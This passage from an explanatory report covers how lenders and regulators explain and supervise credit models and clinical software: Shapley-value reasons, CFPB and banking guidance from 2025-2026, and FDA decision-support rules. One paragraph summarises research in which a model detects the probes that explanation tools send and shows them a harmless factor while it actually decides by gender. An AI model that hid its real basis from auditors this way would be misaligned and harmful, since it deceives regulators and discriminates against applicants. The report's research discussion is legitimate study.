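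Even when lenders used simple points tables, the stated reason for a refusal depended on a choice of comparison. But each factor in such a table contributes its points regardless of the others, so the applicant's shortfalls against the average, minus the points by which the applicant beat it on other factors, add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's total score and the average total.

### When two factors matter only together

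A learned model might refuse applicants who have both low income and high debt, but approve those who have only one of the two. If it refuses an applicant who has both, the lender must divide that refusal into separate reasons.

Many lenders and software companies use Shapley values for this. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee adapted them to learned models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP. The factors take the place of the players, and the model's output takes the place of the winnings. For n factors, the value of factor i is

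φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors that does not include i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and the sum covers every such set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a baseline, meaning some other applicant or group. If the factors are switched one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's, the Shapley value of factor i is the average change in the output when i is switched, taken over all possible orders.

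Two factors, income and debt, can be switched in two orders. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the baseline is an applicant with a high income and low debt. If income switches first, the application is still approved because debt is low, and the later switch in debt produces the refusal. If debt switches first, the later switch in income produces the refusal. Each factor produces the refusal in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

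The model would also approve two other kinds of applicant, and either could serve as the baseline:

| Baseline applicant, whom the model approves | Value for income | Value for debt | Reason the lender would state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0.5 | 0.5 | Income and debt |
| High income, high debt | 1 | 0 | Income |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 1 | Debt |

When the refused applicant is compared with someone who earns well but owes a lot, the two differ only in income, so the refusal is attributed entirely to income. Every row uses the same model and the same refused applicant.

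Averaging over a large group avoids the extremes but not the choice. Suppose that 20% of all applicants have low incomes, 50% have high debts and 10% have both. The average output for the group is then 0.1. Giving everyone the refused applicant's low income raises it to 0.5, while giving everyone the high debt raises it only to 0.2. With both, it is 1. Income therefore gets

½(0.5 − 0.1) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.6

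and debt gets

½(0.2 − 0.1) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.3

The lender would name income first. If it instead compared the applicant only with people who sought the same card, of whom 50% have low incomes, 20% have high debts and 10% have both, the values would swap and it would name debt first. In this model, the trait that is rarer in the comparison group always gets the larger value.

For a scorecard, the Shapley value of a factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average, which is the calculation in the official commentary. The commentary's two methods are therefore equivalent to Shapley values with two different baselines. The commentary also allows any other method that produces "substantially similar" results. This test is usable for a scorecard, but a model with interacting factors has no separate points for income and debt, so it is hard to know what the results should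 be similar to.

The interacting model is also readable. MYCIN's builders would have written it as one rule with two conditions, and the WHY command would have displayed the whole rule. The difficulty comes from having to list factors separately. That format suits models that add factors together, but it fits an expert system's rules almost as badly as it fits a neural network. A notice that lists both "income" and "debt" would probably satisfy Regulation B, but the applicant would not learn that improving either one would have been enough. A notice that names only one may leave out a principal reason.

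### Experiments on explanation methods

Real models have dozens or hundreds of factors, and software usually estimates the explanation instead of calculating it exactly. Three research projects between 2020 and 2022 tested how reliable the results were.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to the same predictions, using data that included German loan applications and American criminal records. They measured how many top factors two methods shared, and whether the methods agreed on the order of those factors and the direction of their effects. The methods often disagreed. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met such disagreements in their work, and found that practitioners tended to settle them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. The reasons in a lender's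 refusal notice could therefore depend on which method its staff preferred.

Disagreement can be innocent, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also cheat. Both methods explain a model by submitting altered copies of a person's data and measuring how the output changes. Many of these copies combine traits that no real person would have, and Slack and colleagues built a model that recognised them. On realistic data from the German loan set of 1,000 applicants, the model decided by gender. On the artificial copies it used a harmless factor, and the explanations then pointed to that factor. The trick worked more reliably on LIME than on SHAP. It required deliberate deception, and a supervisor who compared the model's approval rates for real men and women would have noticed the discrimination immediately.

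*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) came closest to the conditions of American lending. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test software from seven companies, along with open-source tools, on credit models of varying complexity. One test was whether the tools could find the factors that drove a refusal, as a notice requires. Some could do so reliably even for complex models, but no tool was best on every test, and the results depended heavily on how the user set up the tool. This is more encouraging than the other two results because it suggests that a careful lender can find factors that actually affected the decision, though it cannot treat any one tool's output as the only correct list.

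### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid having to explain black box models by not using them for important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of applicants, nobody reading a single notice can tell whether that applicant is among the 10% for whom it is wrong.

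Rudin argues that complex models, usually defended as better predictors, often differ very little in accuracy from simple ones when the data are well prepared and arranged in meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. One general reason to expect this is that when many different models fit a data set about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin and Radin give an example from lending in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models of home-equity borrowers. Rudin's team found that a readable model predicted about as well, and entered it instead of explaining a black box.

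In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data, and several predicted default better than logistic regression, the lenders' standard formula. A lender therefore cannot assume that its old scorecard is good enough, though the result does not refute Rudin, because logistic regression is not the best readable model available. Small gains in accuracy can matter to a bank with millions of loans and to applicants whom a cruder model would wrongly refuse.

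In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess compare a regulator who restricts lenders to fully transparent models with one who permits complex models and audits them. They find that the restriction does more harm than good if the best predictor is complex and the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's. They also find that audits work better when they target a particular harm, such as a racial disparity, than when they summarise the whole model.

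Rudin's argument is strongest where the law requires a true reason for each person, as it does for adverse action notices. A readable model removes the risk that the explanation misdescribes the calculation, but the reasons still depend on the choice of comparison group, as the scorecard with two sets of reasons showed.

### What the withdrawn circulars changed

Under the Biden administration, the CFPB issued two circulars that applied these duties to complex models. Under the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders still had to comply even if their algorithms prevented them from identifying the reasons for a refusal. A lender therefore could not lawfully use a model to refuse people credit if it could not explain the model's refusals.

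Circular 2023-03 concerned the CFPB's sample form, a checklist of common reasons. Lenders could not tick the nearest item if it was not the actual reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for instance, the CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history". The CFPB expected more detail about surprising factors because customers cannot guess them.

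Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons: the agency now wants to issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and companies have no strong interest in keeping non-binding documents. It does not specifically criticize either circular, and it leaves open reissuing some guidance after a review.

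The legal duty is the same as before. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in a guide for lawyers, NCLC (2025), that withdrawing the circulars did not change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary. These already contained most of what the circulars required. The commentary requires lenders to disclose the factors "actually considered or scored" and makes no exception for complicated systems. A court can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. Lenders do, however, face a lower risk that the CFPB will pursue them for a vague notice.

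### The end of the effects test

The larger change was a CFPB rule, issued on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, also known as disparate impact, a neutral-looking lending practice could be illegal because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

Under the old commentary, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reprints, someone first had to show that a practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The practice could still be lawful if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect.

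Suppose a learned model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. A second model predicts default equally well but approves 58% and 52%. Under the old test, the lender would have had difficulty defending the first model. The comparison requires only the models' decisions and the repayment records, so nobody would need to read either model or choose a baseline, and the trick that worked against LIME and SHAP would fail here.

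The new text of Regulation B states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral factor is now a problem only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. Developers can have such an intention, but a model may also be trained to predict default from some combination of address, employer and rent history that tracks race without anyone having planned it. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can act as proxies in this way. An accurate notice would list "rent history" and perhaps "employer", but the applicant could not see the pattern across thousands of other decisions.

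The CFPB based its argument on the statute rather than on technology, concluding that the "best" reading of the Act does not allow claims based on effects alone. Industry groups mostly agreed, but most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). NCLC replies that the effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977, and that the Act borrows its wording from an employment law that the Supreme Court had already read as covering effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over the change in Washington in May, with co-plaintiffs including SolasAI, whose software FinRegLab had tested. A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*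 (Rouzer, 2026).

The rule did not change adverse action notices. Federal credit law has therefore kept the requirement that is hard to apply to a complex learned model and dropped one that regulators could apply to any model. The CFPB had already changed its practice before the rule. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had told Congress in the spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

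Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims against mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, and several states have their own disparate impact rules. In July 2025, for example, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to the law firm Steptoe. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. This would help an applicant whose rent history was wrong, but not one whose accurate rent history served as a proxy for race.

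## Bank supervision of models: the 2011 guidance and its 2026 replacement

American bank supervisors assume that models will sometimes be wrong. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies told banks that "models are never perfect" and that they should manage the resulting risk like any other. The guidance covered the models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. Credit law gives each refused applicant a right to reasons, and under SR 11-7 supervisors also expected banks to check whether their models' forecasts had come true.

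The guidance belongs to the statistical tradition. It followed OCC guidance on credit scoring from 1997 and on validation from 2000, and it defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition included methods that relied on expert judgement if their output was a number, so an expert system might have qualified. Supervisors would then have expected the bank to compare the system's scores with what borrowers did. The blinded test of MYCIN did not measure outcomes in this way.

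### Three parts of validation

Validation under SR 11-7 meant checking that a model performed as expected for its purpose. People with no stake in the model's approval had to do this work or critically review it, and they needed enough authority to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC called this "effective challenge". The agencies divided validation into evaluating conceptual soundness, monitoring the model on an ongoing basis and analyzing outcomes.

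Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining how developers designed the model. Developers should document the theory behind it, explain the mathematics in detail, justify their data and variables, and compare their approach with alternatives. Published research and industry practice should generally support the design. This part of SR 11-7 comes closest to assuming explicit rules. An economist can defend each factor in a scorecard, but a lender that uses boosted trees has no theory of borrowers that explains each tree. It can document only the training procedure, the data and the developers' choices.

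Other checks of conceptual soundness need no theory. In sensitivity analysis, validators change the inputs slightly and see whether the output moves as they expect, then change several inputs together to look for odd interactions. A validator who raised the applicant's income in steps would have found, without reading any of the trees, that the invented lender's three-tree model refused the applicant for earning more.

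Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the incoming data are accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that customers and markets still resemble those the model was built for. They also study overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores or reverses the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 asked banks to review every model at least once a year.

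Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened afterwards. The best-known form, back-testing, uses data from a period that was not used to build the model and that covers the full span of the forecast. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept testing on a holdout sample as a substitute, meaning data that developers set aside while building the model. Developers often test learned models on a random holdout from the same years as the training data, but a model can do well on that test and still fail when the economy changes.

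### A back-test of default predictions

Suppose a bank's model sorts borrowers into three grades and predicts what share of each will default within a year. The bank takes 10,000 loans that it made after the developers had finished, waits a year and counts the defaults. (The figures are invented.)

| Grade | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | 95% range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
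| A | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 36 to 64 | 55 |
| B | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 72 to 108 | 97 |
| C | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 136 to 184 | 214 |

For n loans with a predicted default rate p, the range is

np ± 1.96 √(np(1 − p))

If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults should fall within this range about 95% of the time. Grades A and B pass, but Grade C fails because 10.7% of its borrowers defaulted instead of 8%.

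The model still ranks borrowers correctly by risk, so a bank that uses it only to decide whom to approve first may not notice a problem. But a bank that uses the 8% to set interest rates or reserves will lose money on grade C. SR 11-7 therefore recommended several tests, some for ranking and others for forecast accuracy.

A failed back-test does not show what went wrong. The developers may have left out an important factor or ignored an interaction between two factors, or the result may be due to chance. Chance is also harder to rule out than it appears from the table, because borrowers do not default independently. A factory closure, for example, can cause many of them to default together. If each pair of grade C borrowers had a default correlation of only 0.003, the range would widen to about 97 to 223, and 214 defaults would fall within it.

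The back-test would be the same for a scorecard, a boosted-tree model or a neural network, since it needs only forecasts and results. With any of them, the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, so the test cannot show whether it should have lent to them. The bank must also wait a year for the results. For models with long forecast horizons, SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures in the meantime, which for loans might include payments missed in the first three months.

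### The changes of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

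| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Could count as a model if the output was a number | Outside the guidance if they are deterministic and no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |
| Review of theory | Validators assess the theory and compare it with alternatives | For some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical" |
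| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Consequence of not following it | Banks "should ensure" that their practices are consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The guidance now covers a neural network that predicts default but not a lending program made up only of loan officers' if-then rules. This is nearly the opposite of a regulation written for expert systems. The exclusion makes sense for a rule such as "send every loan above $1 million to a manager", which estimates nothing and so gives a bank nothing to back-test. It makes less sense for a rule that refuses anyone who has been in a job for under a year. That rule relies on an unstated forecast that these people repay less often, which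 a bank could test as easily as it tests a scorecard.

By changing the review of theory, SR 26-2 removes the main rule-based assumption in SR 11-7. A bank no longer needs to produce an economic theory for a model that never had one. The two substitutes, interpretability measures and benchmarking, both have weaknesses. Krishna and colleagues found that interpretability methods such as SHAP often disagree with one another. Benchmarking compares a model with other models, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a close match could give a bank false comfort. Two models fitted to the same flawed loan records may agree because they share the flaw. Neither substitute replaces outcomes analysis, which SR 26-2 keeps.

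The promise of no supervisory criticism also has a limit. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies reserve the right to act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Examiners could not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, for example by never back-testing a large lending model, but the agencies could still act if that neglect put the bank at risk. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

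### A stable model with a stated purpose

Neither version of the guidance requires a model's reasoning to be readable, but both work best when the model stays the same long enough to be tested. Aldridge and Krawciw argued in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (November 2026) that SR 11-7 and its successors assume a validated model gives consistent outputs for consistent inputs until its next review. This assumption fails for a model that the bank keeps retraining, because retraining is meant to change its outputs.

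They are right about the review cycle, but they understate how much of SR 11-7 dealt with change. Supervisors already expected banks to monitor models between reviews and to validate any material change. SR 26-2 goes further by letting the timing of validation depend on how often the model changes. SR 11-7 assumed that a bank would know when it had a new model and would have time to test it, but not that a model's accuracy would last.

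Retraining makes that difficult. If the bank in the back-test refits its default model every month, it will have replaced the January version twelve times before it has a full year of results for the loans approved using that version. The back-test then measures the bank's method of building models and gives only indirect evidence about the version in use. SR 11-7 recommended testing an old version and its replacement against the same outcomes before switching. A bank can do this every month, but only with loans that neither version has used in training, and the most recent of those have not had time to default.

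A bank may not know that a model has changed. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund whose trading program relies on another company's language model. If the supplier upgrades it, the fund's pattern of returns could shift even though every part of the program still works and no alarm goes off. SR 26-2 tells banks to monitor models they buy, but also notes that suppliers may withhold the code, data or method.

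The other surviving assumption is that development begins with "a clear statement of purpose", which guides the choice of data and tests. For a model that predicts defaults, the statement is easy to write and determines what the bank must later count. A bank might use one language model to summarise complaints, draft letters and answer employees' questions about policy. It could state a purpose for each use, but no single event would show that the model had been right. Many of these outputs are also not "quantitative estimates", so a chatbot that drafts letters would arguably fall outside the definition of a model even if the agencies had not excluded it.

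### The case for and against leaving out generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI carries out a series of actions, such as checking an account and then moving money, with limited human direction. The agencies say they excluded both because the technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that AI is changing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have to deal with the risks.

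There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validators cannot back-test a letter drafted by a language model the way they back-test a default rate, and banks that tried to apply SR 11-7 to language models were unsure what would count as compliance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but criticizes them for taking a risk by not replacing it.

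The article's main concern is agents that work in a chain. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds, but when one agent's output becomes the next one's input, an error can spread through the chain. For example, one agent might read an applicant's income from a payslip, another summarise the risk and a third recommend a decision. If each is right 98% of the time, the errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chain is right only about 94% of the time. Testing each agent separately would not reveal that figure. SR 11-7 already included guidance on the combined risk from models that depend on one another. SR 26-2 does too, but only for models within its scope.

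Leaving generative models out of SR 26-2 creates only a limited gap. Lending law still applies when a language model refuses someone credit, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. Ignoring SR 26-2 is not in itself a ground for criticism, so leaving generative models out does not exempt them from a binding rule. Banks do lack an agreed description of good practice for these models, and the agencies' reason does not fully explain why. Technical advice about language models may date quickly, but independent review and checks on results would remain just as useful as the models change.

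By June examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, without waiting for new guidance, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were trying to contain the risks of AI, citing six people familiar with the efforts.

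### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). In an executive order that autumn, the US government adopted "super intelligence" as a term for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not refer to machines that outperform people. The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, because Bulletin 2026-13 already covers the others. The framework therefore fills part of the gap, but only for examiners of the banks that the OCC supervises. It creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners'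 Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports.

The framework classifies systems mainly by what could go wrong, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, and less by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees with drafts. The framework thus takes account of hand-written rules, which SR 26-2 had left out.

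*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what examiners may look for. The wording is permissive throughout, with "may" where SR 11-7 had "should".

- Documentation: before deployment and after a material change, a bank may record what the system is for, what it is not for, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it.
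- Testing: its range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on how important the use is. For consequential or autonomous systems, the bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, contain it and recover.
- Monitoring: thresholds may reflect how much the bank expects the outputs to vary and how fast the system changes. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm.
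- Human review: a person may approve each output before the bank uses it ("human in the loop"), or watch the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene ("human on the loop").

These suggestions suit varying outputs better than yearly validation does. The framework lists non-determinism and continuous updates as reasons to adapt the usual methods, and its statement of purpose is mostly a list of limits. Rushby's idea of specifying the worst tolerable output applies here, since a bank can bar an agent from sending more than $500 even if it cannot specify every sentence the agent might write.

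The attention to rare events is also well founded. Suppose an agent that handles disputed payments makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 2,000. On average, it handles 99.95% of conversations without a serious mistake, and a test of 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of finding none. The bank would need to test about 6,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, it makes about five serious mistakes daily.

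Human approval of every output would catch some of these, but at a minute per conversation it would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. Monitoring the system costs less, but it may come too late if the payment has already left the bank. The framework allows for this by relating human involvement to volume and reversibility. But it lets each bank decide how much variation is acceptable, and a bank could set a threshold so loose that its monitoring never raised an alarm.

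In April the OCC announced that the three agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The framework is not that public consultation, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request.

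## Clinical decision support that a doctor can check

Bank examiners may ask how closely people oversee an AI system, but in American medicine human oversight can determine whether the regulator examines the software at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much medical software, but Congress has excluded some programs whose advice a doctor can check. These programs are a type of clinical decision support, a broad category that includes drug warnings, risk scores and lists of suggested treatments.

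### Competent human intervention

The idea of exempting software that a doctor can check goes back to a draft FDA policy of September 1987, when expert systems such as MYCIN were the leading examples of medical AI. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of software that the draft exempted from registration and premarket notification: general-purpose products, programs that practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and programs that "provide opportunity for competent human intervention". A 1989 version repeated the list. The intervention had to be possible before the software affected any patient, according to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996).

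*Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) quotes FDA wording that applied this test to expert or knowledge-based systems, so officials certainly had such programs in mind. But they did not require the program to explain its output. The 1989 draft's example of intervention was a clinician using judgement and experience to check the output. MYCIN would presumably have qualified even without its WHY command, because a physician still had to write the prescription. A neural network that printed only a suggested diagnosis would presumably have qualified too. Not everyone thought expert systems were transparent, either. *The wizard behind the curtain* contrasts them with books because users generally cannot see how an expert system reaches its decision.

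The FDA came closer to asking for readable programs in the 1990s. At a workshop in January 1996, summarised in FDA (1996), the official Harvey Rudolph said the agency still had only a draft policy and proposed criteria for judging the risk of medical software. The criteria included how soon someone would have to act on the information, whether it agreed with accepted medical practice, and "clarity of the algorithm". Harry Burke, a physician at New York Medical College, suggested grouping devices by method. He gave peer-reviewed statistical methods their own category and put expert systems in the same category as methods that had not been peer reviewed, giving them no extra trust for their explicit rules.

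In 1998 the FDA wanted an expert system in a medical device to show the reasoning path behind each output, so that the user could judge whether the path was sound. For neural networks, it instead asked designers to justify the training data and to show users the raw data alongside the result. This is good evidence that officials associated readable reasoning with expert systems and already knew it would not suit learned models.

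By then the 1989 exemption was becoming harder to apply. Chuck Furfine, an FDA official, told Washington Technology in 1996 that companies might soon build machines that gave drugs automatically when a patient's condition changed, leaving nobody to intervene. The FDA withdrew the draft in January 2005 because software had become too varied and complex for it, according to the agency's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). The draft never became final, but one version or the other had guided the FDA for a little over 17 years.

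### The four criteria in the Cures Act

Congress returned to the subject in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Under the Act, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
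2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

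Each criterion concerns what the software is intended to do. The one about images and signals excludes many learned models from the exemption. A program that reads X-rays or heart traces, for example, is a device however clearly it explains its answer. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, which falls under the same criterion as images and signals. Independent review therefore matters mainly for software that works from written records and isolated test results.

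Thorogood and colleagues connect the Act with the older test of competent human intervention. The new test is stricter because the doctor must have something to review, as well as stand between the program and the patient. It is uncertain whether Congress took that idea from expert systems. The resemblance is strong, but a doctor can also review the basis of a printed guideline or a colleague's opinion, and learned models were already familiar by 2016.

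### The guidance of 2022 and 2026

The Act does not define "basis", so developers depend on the FDA's non-binding guidance. The FDA issued a final version in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026 and corrected the replacement on 29 January. The consulting firm Innolitics has published a transcript, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the "general approach", which may include the logic or methods |
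| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | The FDA may treat it like a single recommendation |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third criterion | Fail the fourth criterion |

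Most of the disclosures are the same in both versions. Developers should state the software's purpose, users, patients and required data. They should describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The output should also flag relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the record.

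The change from "logic or methods" to "general approach" makes the description easier to write for developers of neural networks, who can truthfully explain that the model learned from past cases. But the FDA still makes rule-based assumptions elsewhere. It thinks it helps doctors to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient", and its examples include matching a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, criticises the agency's silence on AI. This criticism is slightly too strong, since the FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the possible approaches and discusses one model trained on 100,000 cases. However, the FDA does not discuss what counts as the basis of a language model's advice.

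In 2022 the FDA insisted on a list of options because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* explains that the FDA thought this bias might arise when software offered one answer. Under the 2026 policy, which the law firm Hooper Lundy also describes, a developer may offer one recommendation where only one is appropriate. For example, the FDA describes a program that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did. The leniency makes sense, because adding inferior drugs to a list would not help doctors think. But the developer has to decide when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one drug may not learn that the developer had ruled out another.

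BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports that Brad Thompson, a lawyer who specialises in medical regulation, objected in 2022 to the FDA's limit on software for time-critical decisions because Congress had never mentioned them. The limit then belonged to the third criterion, as Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains. The FDA moved it to the fourth in January 2026, and its correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference under the third that the National Law Review noticed. The limit now has a stronger basis in the statute, since a doctor with no time cannot review anything. In practice little has changed, and Covington notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions are time-critical, though its examples give some idea. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart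 disease can benefit from the FDA's leniency, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot, and a sepsis alarm is also a device.

### The basis of three recommendations

A drug-interaction rule fits the fourth criterion almost perfectly. The FDA gives the example of software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more toxic as potassium falls. The rule might show a warning if the patient has a digoxin prescription and a potassium result below the laboratory's normal range. The doctor can check the result (say, 3.1 when the range starts at 3.5), the prescription and the drug's official label. Those facts justify the warning, and they also caused the program to display it. European law takes no account of this. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect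 contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, as Thorogood and colleagues report.

The reason to believe a learned risk score is usually the model's record on other patients, not the calculation that produced the score. Suppose a model fitted to old patient records gives someone an 18% risk of a heart attack within five years. The calculation uses perhaps thousands of weights, which the doctor cannot usefully review. If 172 of 1,000 validation patients with scores between 15% and 20% had heart attacks, the score looks sound. But if 60 of those patients had kidney disease and 21 of the 60 had heart attacks, their true risk was nearer 35%. A doctor whose patient has kidney disease then has a good reason to distrust the 18%, without knowing anything about the weights.

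The FDA takes this approach in its example of a learned model, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The program fails the fourth criterion because the developer did not adequately disclose which data it takes from the record, give enough detail about the development and validation data for a doctor to judge whether the results would generalise, or show which key variables influenced each recommendation. By implication, a learned model could pass if its developer supplied all of this information. A developer can readily publish the first two kinds. The key variables are harder to supply, because the list depends on the explanation method and the comparison group, as it does in notices to refused borrowers.

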